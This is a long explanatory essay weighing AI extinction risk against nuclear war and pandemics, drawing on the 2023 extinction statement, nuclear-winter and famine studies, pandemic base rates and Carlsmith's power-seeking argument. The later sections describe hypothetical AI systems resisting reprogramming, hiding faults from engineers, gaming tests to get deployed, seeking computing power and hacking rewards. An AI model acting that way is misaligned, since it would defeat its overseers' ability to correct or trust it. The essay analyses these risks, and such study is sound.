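# Is the risk of human extinction from AI comparable to pandemics and nuclear war? The arguments and the evidence

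## The 2023 statement and what it claims

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, acting on their own or used by people, cause the death of every human. The physicist Stephen Hawking and a few other public figures warned of it in the 2010s, and a small community of researchers worked on the problem, but most computer scientists paid it little attention. In May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People have argued about the comparison ever since. Plagues have killed many millions of people, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but extinction from AI has no such precedent, and critics call it speculation.

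### The sentence and the people who signed it

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called on the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the signatories had not said what the dangers were, how severe they were, how to reduce them, or who should do so.

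More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day it was published, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for their work on neural networks, head the list. Soon after them come Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three leading AI companies. Some other signatories have professional experience with the risks of pandemics or nuclear war, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

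It is harder to say who declined to sign. The Center pointed out that no leader of Meta had signed, and Roose reported that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led Meta's AI research at the time, had not signed as of that Tuesday, but neither account establishes that the Center asked them. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher and teacher, disagreed openly. A week later, in his letter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023), he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but could not understand how AI could lead to extinction. He ended by promising to talk to people who thought otherwise.

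The Center limited the statement to one sentence. Its preamble explained that people were already discussing a broad range of AI risks but could still find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe ones, and that a succinct statement might help. The Center also wanted experts who took those risks seriously to learn how many others did. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite people who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies. He could learn from an open letter that another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published in March 2023. It demanded a six-month pause in training the largest models, and more than a thousand people signed it, but few of them came from the leading laboratories. The Center's statement asked for no policy, and chief executives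 of those laboratories signed it.

The drawback was that you can't infer much about what signatories believe from their signatures. That same week, an AI professor complained in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”…* that a warning in such terms was bound to cause alarm, so the people issuing it ought to be more specific.

### Four readings of "alongside"

Most of the statement's ambiguity comes from the word "alongside." A reader can take it to mean that extinction from AI is as probable as pandemics and nuclear war, that it is equally severe, that the evidence for the risk is equally strong, or that it deserves equal attention from the world. Someone can accept the last of these claims while rejecting the other three.

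The statement compares an outcome, extinction, with two kinds of event, pandemics and nuclear wars, so it is hard to say what equal probability would mean. Nearly everyone usually survives a pandemic. Another pandemic in the next hundred years is close to certain, but one that kills everyone is far less likely. The signatories gave no figure for either kind of pandemic, or for AI.

Comparing severity raises the same problem. Extinction from AI would be far worse than COVID-19, so the two are not equally severe if the statement is read literally. If the intended comparison is with extinction by a virus or nuclear weapons, the severity is equal by definition because everyone dies in each case. The comparison then provides no information about AI.

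The organisers did not really claim that the evidence was as strong for AI as for pandemics and nuclear war. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists were discussing a weapon nobody had yet built. His comparison puts AI at an earlier stage than today's nuclear arsenals.

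Attention is the last of the four, and the only one the signatories endorsed. They recommended that "mitigating the risk" should be a global priority, which is advice about effort. They didn't quite call for equal attention, since an item can be added to a list of priorities without being ranked level with the others. Nor does a priority have to rest on a known probability. The advice still has some factual content, because nobody could sensibly recommend reducing a risk of extinction that they believed to be zero.

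The Center's publicity went further than its statement. Its press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which most readers will take as a comparison of how large the two risks are. Further down, Hendrycks asked for "the same level of effort" as the world had put into nuclear risk, which is again a claim about attention. *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*, from Australia's ABC, quotes a blunter line he wrote to Vincent, that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". Journalists mostly followed the headline, and within hours they had turned a recommendation about priorities into a comparison of size. Roose wrote of a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, and Bove (2023), in Fortune, of threats to humanity's survival "on par with" them.

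At least one signatory, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, was dismayed. Two days after publication, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as putting three dangers "in the same bucket" and asking for the same effort on AI as on future pandemics, which seemed to him "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have looked harder at the word "extinction". His case is a problem for anyone who uses the list to count experts who believe in the risk, because the wording gives no way to tell how many others signed without believing in it.

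The attention reading also has opponents. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that recent progress had perhaps raised the chance of some future AI system wiping out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority. They argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. COVID-19 was still circulating and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, whereas they thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If the signatories did think current systems might kill everyone, they asked, why were the company heads who had signed not shutting down their data centres? The question is fair, but their argument relies on a guess about what several hundred people believed, and they offered no survey to support it.

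Other critics questioned the signatories' motives. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the warning a distraction from the industry's present conduct, such as data theft and heavy energy use. Lazar and colleagues added that regulation aimed at future rogue systems would entrench the companies asking for it. Both points are reasons to be suspicious of the chief executives who signed, but they apply less to the many university professors who also signed, and they are not evidence about whether the risk exists.

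Lila Ibrahim signed the statement as chief operating officer of Google DeepMind and is now its chief AI readiness officer. Three years later, in August 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer signed a statement warning AI could cause human extinction* (Royle, 2026) reported that when Fortune asked her how likely extinction was, she answered "It's not zero" and said anything beyond that would be a guess. She added that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, and in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Drive Humanity To Extinction?* she similarly described open discussion of risk as a duty of developers. Her answer is compatible with the statement she signed but gives almost no support to the article's headline, since even a one-in-a-billion chance is not zero.

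### Extinction and lesser disasters

Extinction means the death of every human being, which is a very demanding standard. More than eight billion people are alive, so a disaster that killed 99.9% of them would still leave about eight million survivors.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control over its own future. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but not everyone. Studies often set their own threshold for that share, 10% being a common one. The three terms come apart in ways that are easy to miss:

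| Imagined event | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nuclear war kills three billion people, and the survivors rebuild within two centuries | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems take over every government for good, and nobody dies | No | Yes | No |
| A war kills nine people in ten, and their descendants never get beyond village life | No | Yes | Yes |
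| A disease kills every human being | Yes | Yes | No (nobody survives) |

The takeover in which nobody dies causes the most confusion. Many people who worry about AI fear this outcome and call it an existential risk, which listeners take to mean extinction. In the public letter of March 2023, as the think tank Brookings recounts, the signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", while the May statement was about extinction. Evidence that people might lose control of AI directly supports the worry in the March letter, but it supports the worry about extinction only with a further argument about why the systems in charge would kill everybody or let everybody die.

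### How AI might do the harm

Shortly before releasing the statement, the Center circulated an account of Bengio's views on how an AI might come to pursue goals that clash badly with human interests. DW summarised four ways this might happen.

Bengio worried mainly about misuse, in which a malevolent person instructs an AI to do something terrible and the system complies. Lazar and colleagues also stressed this risk. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help will probably be able to do any harm that a rogue AI might one day do, and much sooner.

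His next route was a badly specified goal. This is a form of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. It can happen without malice on anyone's part. Suppose a company tells a system to reduce the number of customer complaints, and the system disables the complaints form. This meets the target but leaves the company worse off. The fear about extinction is that the same mismatch between what a system is told to do and what people intend could occur in a system with far greater abilities and far wider access.

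Bengio also worried about subgoals, the intermediate steps that a system works out for itself on the way to a target. Some subgoals, such as getting more computing power, getting money and staying switched on, are useful for nearly any target. An AI system that gains or keeps resources, access or influence for this reason is power-seeking, whatever its final aim. The last of his routes is competition between AI systems, in which the ones that protect their own survival may win out, much as natural selection favoured self-preservation in animals.

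Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Misaligned, power-seeking systems could cause this by force or deception, but it does not require a system to have any particular motive. People could also cause it themselves by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

These arguments do not yet include a way for AI to kill people. Bengio's argument relies on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Some people find it obvious that a superintelligence could kill everyone if it had reason to, but Ng did not.

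### Five questions for each case

Since the disputants so often talk about different things, it helps to put the same questions to nuclear war, to pandemics and to AI.

- Has anything like it happened? Past events supply a base rate, meaning the frequency with which things of a kind have occurred, and forecasters start from that. Human extinction itself has never happened, and nobody would be here to count it if it had, so for all three dangers the useful record is one of smaller relatives.
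- Do people understand the mechanism? Someone should be able to explain how each cause produces the next effect. Ng's objection belongs here.
- Does the capability exist now? Governments already own nuclear warheads. Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories believed runaway AI still waited on a scientific advance, and a good part of their case about urgency depends on that supposition.
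- Is there a pathway to the last human? A pathway is a stated sequence of steps from the cause to extinction, and it has to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in bunkers. A mechanism that kills billions may stop well short of them.
- Can anyone test the claim? There should be some observation that would make a believer less confident or a sceptic more worried. Schneier offered something of this sort when he borrowed a remark from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected merely annoying machines to arrive long before belligerent ones. If Brooks is right, warnings will come first.

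Answering "no" to one of these questions does not necessarily settle a case. Hendrycks's own analogy to nuclear weapons is an example. In 1939 no atomic bomb had gone off and nobody could build one, so a physicist who worried about nuclear weapons would have had to answer "no" about both precedent and capability. But physicists had just worked out how a uranium nucleus splits, and they could measure in a laboratory whether each split released enough neutrons to set off more.

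## How strong the evidence is that nuclear war or a pandemic could end humanity

On 6 August 1945, the United States dropped a bomb as powerful as 15,000 tons of TNT on the Japanese city of Hiroshima. Rutgers University climate scientist Alan Robock estimates in *Nuclear winter* (2010) that about 150,000 people died, many of them in the fires that followed the explosion. Three days after the Hiroshima bombing, a second bomb killed tens of thousands of people in Nagasaki. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

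The claim that nuclear war or a pandemic could kill everyone is an inference from smaller disasters. The inference for nuclear war is better studied, but it has several weak steps.

### Warheads, false alarms and fallout

Nine countries have roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The United States and Russia hold about nine in ten of them. Many of these weapons are several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

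A nuclear war could start by mistake. In November 1979 computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on high clouds as American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and aides activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before anyone had worked out what it was. These incidents are good evidence that an error could lead to war, but much weaker evidence of how often it would, since nobody knows what share of such alarms would end in a launch. None has so far, which could mean that the safeguards work or that people were lucky.

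The explosions themselves could not come close to killing everyone, because most people live far from any plausible target. Radioactive fallout reaches further, but Ladish argues in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* that it would be almost impossible to kill every human with radiation from today's arsenals, even if someone aimed them for that purpose. Wind spreads fallout very unevenly, and many countries in the southern hemisphere would get little of it. By his figures, a one-megaton bomb exploded at ground level would contaminate about 7,000 square kilometres at 100 rads an hour or more, enough to give an unsheltered person a dangerous dose within hours. Even if all 12,000 warheads were that large (most are far smaller) and no contaminated areas overlapped, the fallout would cover 85 million square kilometres at that level, a little over half of the world's land.

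That leaves hunger as the main route to extinction.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

About a third of a nuclear explosion's energy is released as light and heat, which set fire to flammable material for kilometres around. The blast wave that follows blows out many of the flames, but it also breaks gas lines and collapses buildings, which then burn more easily when embers and sparks restart the fires. With enough fuel and the right weather, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with a strong column of hot air rising above it.

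The effect on the climate depends on how high the smoke rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has no rain, so soot that gets there stays for years. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher. Winds spread it around the planet. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the surface cools, less water evaporates and less rain falls. Researchers in the 1980s named this result nuclear winter.

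Robock concedes that nobody can test the whole theory in the real world, so he relies on partial analogues. The eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year, and New England had crop-killing frosts in every summer month of 1816. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it higher, much as in the models. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest war the modellers usually consider would send up 250 times as much. The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 fit the theory less well, because the smoke from about 700 burning wells never reached the stratosphere and had little effect on climate. Robock answers that burning cities and refineries would produce far more smoke.

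The modern round of research began when Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, simulated a subtropical war, with India and Pakistan in mind, in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs fall on cities. They assumed that the fires would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by about 1.25°C for several years and was still half a degree colder than normal after ten years. A war between the United States and Russia might produce 150 million tonnes of soot. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, put that much into two climate models, and the average global surface temperature fell by more than 8°C in both.

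In 2022 a team that included Robock estimated how much food would be left (summarised in the NZ Herald). They fed the simulated weather into a model of four staple crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and a model of ocean fisheries. They estimated the calories available in each country in the second year after the war, assuming that people had eaten all stored food in the first year, international food trade had stopped, and half of the grain normally fed to livestock went to people. Then they calculated how many people each country could feed at 1,911 calories a day if everyone else got nothing.

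| Soot in the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
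| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are for wars between India and Pakistan. The last is for a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked. Journalists tend to quote the headline estimates, that more than 2 billion people could die in the first kind of war and more than 5 billion in the second.

Most of those deaths depend on how the survivors behave as well as on the weather. The modellers found that even the 47-million-tonne war would leave enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row therefore come largely from the assumption that countries stop trading, which is plausible but is not a finding of climate science. The modellers left out most of the ways farmers might adapt, such as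 greenhouses and hardier crops, and unusual foods such as seaweed or protein grown from methane, all of which could reduce the deaths. They also left out radioactive contamination, extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could increase them. It is hard to tell which set of omissions matters more.

### How high the soot would rise

All of these figures assume that the soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which not everyone accepts. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same 100 bombs as Robock in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), but modelled the fireball and the fire as well as the climate. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million that Robock had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather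 soon removed it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

They also ran a version in which they placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly between 9 and 13 kilometres up, and found much the same cooling as Robock's group. This shows that the two sides largely agree about the climate and disagree about the fire. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the Los Alamos work with a 2014 study from the other side, also traces the difference in results to the source of the soot and the type of fire.

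Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos researchers had simulated too little fuel, too much wind and too short a fire (40 minutes). They also objected that the model ignored the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which would push the smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos researchers ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and said that their wind was gentle enough for a firestorm to form. They defended the short run on the grounds that any soot that could reach the upper atmosphere is released early. They agreed that the missing heat needed more research and that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where most buildings are concrete.

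I think that last point is the main disagreement, and neither side has an experiment that could settle it. The cities of the 1940s did burn in firestorms, but they had far more wood in them. A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, looked at the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). According to ZME Science, they found that fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect.

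Livermore also designs nuclear weapons, yet its result for city centres is close to Robock's, which makes it harder to settle the dispute by looking at who employs the scientists. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, shows that since the 1980s university researchers have mostly found severe effects, while researchers at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. He adds that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that nuclear winter would undermine, since a country that struck first would starve along with its victim. He is probably right that this has affected what people choose to study, but it has no bearing on how high smoke would rise over a burning city such as Karachi.

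At Congress's request, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The committee traced the effects of detonations through fire, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society, and warned that the uncertainty grows with every step. It had more confidence in climate models than in predictions of how a war would go, how cities would burn or how societies would react. It did no modelling of its own and, on Ross's reading, largely avoided saying which of the rival studies was more credible. Its instructions excluded fallout.

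The committee questioned the largest scenarios. It suggested 2,000 warheads as a plausible baseline for a major war, assuming each side would hold back about half of its stockpile. It also wanted future studies to include a realistic mix of urban and other targets. The worst scenario in the famine table has 4,400 warheads, all used on cities. This is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, though it is still possible. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

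### From most people to the last one

The famine model covered countries with 6.7 billion people. The largest war would kill 360 million of those people directly and, if the pessimists are right about the soot, leave another 5.3 billion without food. About a billion would still be alive at the end of the second year.

Those billion people could still die later. The published death toll stops before the third and fourth years, when harvests in this scenario are at their worst and crops supply around 90% fewer calories than before the war. The climate would stay disrupted for about a decade. Simulated wheat in Australia held up well, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, though both could expect many refugees. The modellers did not estimate the chance that everyone would die, and their results can't easily be turned into one, because extinction depends on the best-placed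 communities and the model uses national averages.

Luke Oman, a climate scientist, worked with Robock on early simulations of the 150-million-tonne war. When asked, he put the chance that such a war would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He started from the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which may have cooled the world as severely and which humans survived with stone tools. He expected people in the southern hemisphere to live on fish and poorer harvests, and assumed that a few thousand survivors would be enough to keep the species going.

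Oman acknowledged that his estimate was weak. He had never made one like it before, and he said later papers suggested that Toba caused a milder climate shock than he had assumed. If a milder shock had nearly wiped people out, the risk from a nuclear winter would be significantly higher than his figure. Two of his colleagues also thought the probability very low, but all three climate scientists were giving their impressions rather than measurements.

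Other writers have used much stronger language. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Winter* quotes researchers in the 1980s who warned that they could not exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* compares nuclear winter to the event that killed the dinosaurs, but the same passage predicts the death of "most humans and large animals", not all of them. Robock told the NZ Herald that a nuclear winter "could kill most of humanity". The famine research supports the claim that most people could die, but no stronger claim.

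One participant in the online discussion of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* thought nuclear weapons alone were very unlikely to cause extinction, but worried that a country fighting an all-out war might also release biological weapons. This concern is reasonable, and it means that an estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear war depends partly on an estimate of the risk from disease.

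### What past pandemics show

The influenza pandemic of 1918 probably killed about 50 million people, although serious estimates run from 17 million to 100 million. That range is roughly 1% to 6% of the 1.8 billion or so people then alive. For Covid-19, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of humanity. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and Europe's population eventually recovered.

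Because so many epidemics are on record, researchers can estimate how often large ones occur. In a 2021 paper in the journal PNAS, Marco Marani and three colleagues made such estimates from a catalogue of epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity by dividing its deaths by the world's population and by its length in years. More intense epidemics were rarer, but the probability fell slowly as intensity rose, so very intense ones were more likely than a bell curve would suggest. The researchers put the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 at about 2%, and of one like the 1918 flu at 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on the period. They warned that these probabilities could as much as triple in the coming decades because new diseases have been emerging faster.

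This is a real base rate, and neither nuclear war nor AI has one as good. But it covers disasters that kill a few people in every hundred, so extending the curve to extinction is questionable. Duke University, where two of the researchers worked, did this when it announced the paper. It reported that a pandemic capable of killing everyone was statistically likely within 12,000 years, a calculation that does not appear in the paper.

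That result is hard to reconcile with the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural disease had carried a 1 in 12,000 chance of extinction every year, the odds of lasting that long would have been about 1 in 17 million. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the same reasoning to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together. They concluded that the risk was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. This limit may not hold for the modern world, because early humans lived in scattered bands and had no aircraft to carry infections between continents. But modern people also have vaccines, hospitals and knowledge of germs, and there are several thousand times as many of them.

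There are also biological reasons for optimism. A disease needs living hosts to spread, and there are fewer to infect as people die or avoid each other. Immune systems vary, so some people usually survive infections that kill their neighbours. Some communities are so isolated that an outbreak may end before it reaches them. Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty found in 2006 that infectious disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of the recorded extinctions of other species in the previous 500 years, often alongside other threats.

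### Why engineered disease worries people more

These reassurances apply to natural diseases. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host does not in itself help a germ do that. A person who wanted to cause harm would not be limited to what natural selection favours, and might look for a combination of properties that it has had no tendency to produce. The 200,000-year survival record offers no reassurance about engineered diseases, because for nearly all of that time nobody could make one.

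Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the danger in a 2017 paper in the journal Health Security. They had no engineered pandemics to count, so they used three indirect methods. The first was a survey of experts at a 2008 conference. The second combined estimates of how often research accidents might start a pandemic with an assumption about what share of those pandemics would kill everyone. The third extrapolated the statistical pattern in the sizes of past wars and terrorist attacks to the whole human population. The three estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

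Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged this. They wanted to know whether biosecurity spending was worth the money, and argued that it was, even on their lower estimates, because extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations. But their estimates are weak evidence of the probability itself. The survey recorded opinions, the accident model relied on a guess at its most important step, and the extrapolation assumed that a pattern fitted to thousands or millions of deaths would still hold for billions.

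Experts who rank engineered disease above natural disease rely on an argument about mechanism. It is a good argument, and most people who work on these risks accept it. But it also means that the pandemic most likely to cause extinction has no precedent, which is the same objection critics raise to the claim that AI could cause extinction.

### Multiplying the two factors

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the part that nobody has measured. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance of getting through one year without a war is then 0.99, and the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one nuclear war in the century. To get the chance of extinction, multiply by the probability that such a war would kill everyone:

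| Assumed chance of extinction, given a nuclear war | Chance of extinction within a century |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 160 |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 16 |

The top two rows use Oman's range. The others aren't based on any study, but people who distrust his reasoning could defend at least some of them. The answer changes by a factor of 10,000 from the top row to the bottom.

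The 1% yearly risk is an assumption too, but history limits it a little. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear attack, as the world has, would have been about 44%, so the figure is compatible with the record. At 5% a year, the chance would have been under 2%. A yearly risk of 0.1% would fit the record even better, and would cut the chance of war over a century from 63% to about 10%. That is a large difference for nuclear policy, but it changes the final answer by a factor of less than seven.

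The two factors also have to refer to the same kind of war. The National Academies' scenarios range from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads. A single detonation would count as a nuclear war under the first factor but carry almost no risk of extinction, so multiplying the chance of any nuclear war by the deadliness of the largest one gives an answer that is too high.

The same calculation can be used to estimate the extinction risk from disease. On Marani's figures, which come from counting real epidemics, the chance of a pandemic as bad as the 1918 one in a century is between about 26% and 85%. The chance that a natural pandemic would kill everyone is again a judgement, though the long survival of our species is some reason to keep the estimate low. For engineered disease, both the chance of a pandemic and the chance that it would kill everyone are judgements.

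Researchers can count nuclear warheads and simulate with some confidence how much a given amount of soot would cool the climate. They have to use judgement to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war, how high the smoke would rise and what would happen to the last survivors. The National Academies concluded that nobody can yet put precise numbers on the environmental and social outcomes of any given nuclear war. Critics who call nuclear war and pandemics known risks and AI a speculative one are right about disasters that kill millions, but estimates of the extinction risk from nuclear war and pandemics also rest on expert judgement.

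## Carlsmith's six-premise argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI

No AI system has ever taken power from humanity, so anyone estimating the chance of it has to reason step by step, much as Oman did for nuclear winter. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, did this more explicitly than most. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities.

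Carlsmith considered only the danger from AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives, and left out people who use AI to do harm. He chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

### The six premises

By 2070, the argument goes:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them.
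2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
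6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, for example, applies to a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Other researchers have used his list as a template, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to his premises.

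The feasibility premise has three conditions. A system has to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It has to plan, which means using a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. And that model has to be good enough to predict what would happen if the system had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, planned its moves but didn't meet the third condition, because its model covered only the game. Carlsmith gave this premise a 65% probability.

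Carlsmith gave the incentives premise a probability of 80%, mainly because planning is so useful. Much of the work of running a company or a laboratory requires working out which actions will lead to which results. Developers might also end up with systems that plan when they didn't need them to, because training one general system and adapting it may be the cheapest method, or because planning may emerge in a system trained to do something else very well. His main doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do the same work without planning. He also noted that people who say a machine will need some human ability to do a human task have often been wrong.

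### Why power helps with almost any aim

Carlsmith uses the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid to show that misalignment does not by itself threaten humanity's future. The system's designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. People might die, but engineers could find the fault and fix it.

If the system can plan and understands its own situation, it has a reason to hack into other computers, because more computing power would help it work out how to get electricity to its favoured town. It also has a reason to resist engineers who try to reprogram it, or to hide the fault from them, because it would fail at its objective if they reprogrammed it. It has reasons to want computing power and survival, even though nobody gave it a desire for either, because both help it achieve the objective it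 already had.

These are the subgoals that worried Bengio, and philosophers call the idea behind them instrumental convergence. Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the idea, also listed keeping one's present objectives, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology.

Carlsmith defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, so power is useful almost by definition. He says that whether an AI system will act on this is an empirical question. It might not if training produces a system with faulty objectives that never considers plans for gaining power. He hoped for this outcome, but thought it would be a "delicate dance", because the system would have to know that power would help it and consistently ignore that fact.

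Carlsmith's experimental evidence was one small study in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Yet the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the barricades, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. This shows that a system can discover the value of resources without being rewarded for acquiring them. It shows much less about systems that plan in the real world because, as Carlsmith says, it isn't clear how much these agents planned, and nobody was trying to train them not to do this.

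Power-seeking also makes AI a different kind of danger from nuclear war and pandemics, because a power-seeking AI could plan ways around people's efforts to stop it. Radioactive fallout is hard to clean up, but it doesn't respond to the cleanup. A virus is closer to AI because it spreads and can evolve to evade treatments, though it does so without planning.

### From misalignment to disempowerment

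Developers of modern AI systems mostly cannot write an objective directly into them. Instead, they reward good behaviour and hope that the system learns the intended objective. Carlsmith describes two ways this can go wrong.

One is a badly chosen reward, a version of Bengio's badly specified goal. Researchers rewarded a system in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained with human feedback to grasp objects, learned to move its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it had grasped them.

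The other problem can arise even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits. Similarly, humans evolved to want sex and status because these used to lead to descendants, but people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

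Engineers usually fix such faults by trial and error, but Carlsmith sees three obstacles to that here. Developers do not understand well how their systems reach decisions. A system with bad objectives might behave well in tests because passing them gets it deployed. If it then gained power, people might not get another chance to correct the fault.

Carlsmith gave the alignment premise a probability of only 40%. He reasoned that a system needs to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, and that developers can limit its abilities and what it has access to. He compared this to hiring a contractor who may care only about his own income, which is fine so long as nobody gives him access to the company's bank account. Carlsmith also thought that training systems hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

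Carlsmith gave the damage premise 65%. If misaligned systems look attractive, somebody careless will probably use them, and competitors may feel they have to follow. But the premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and he expected smaller accidents to give warning first.

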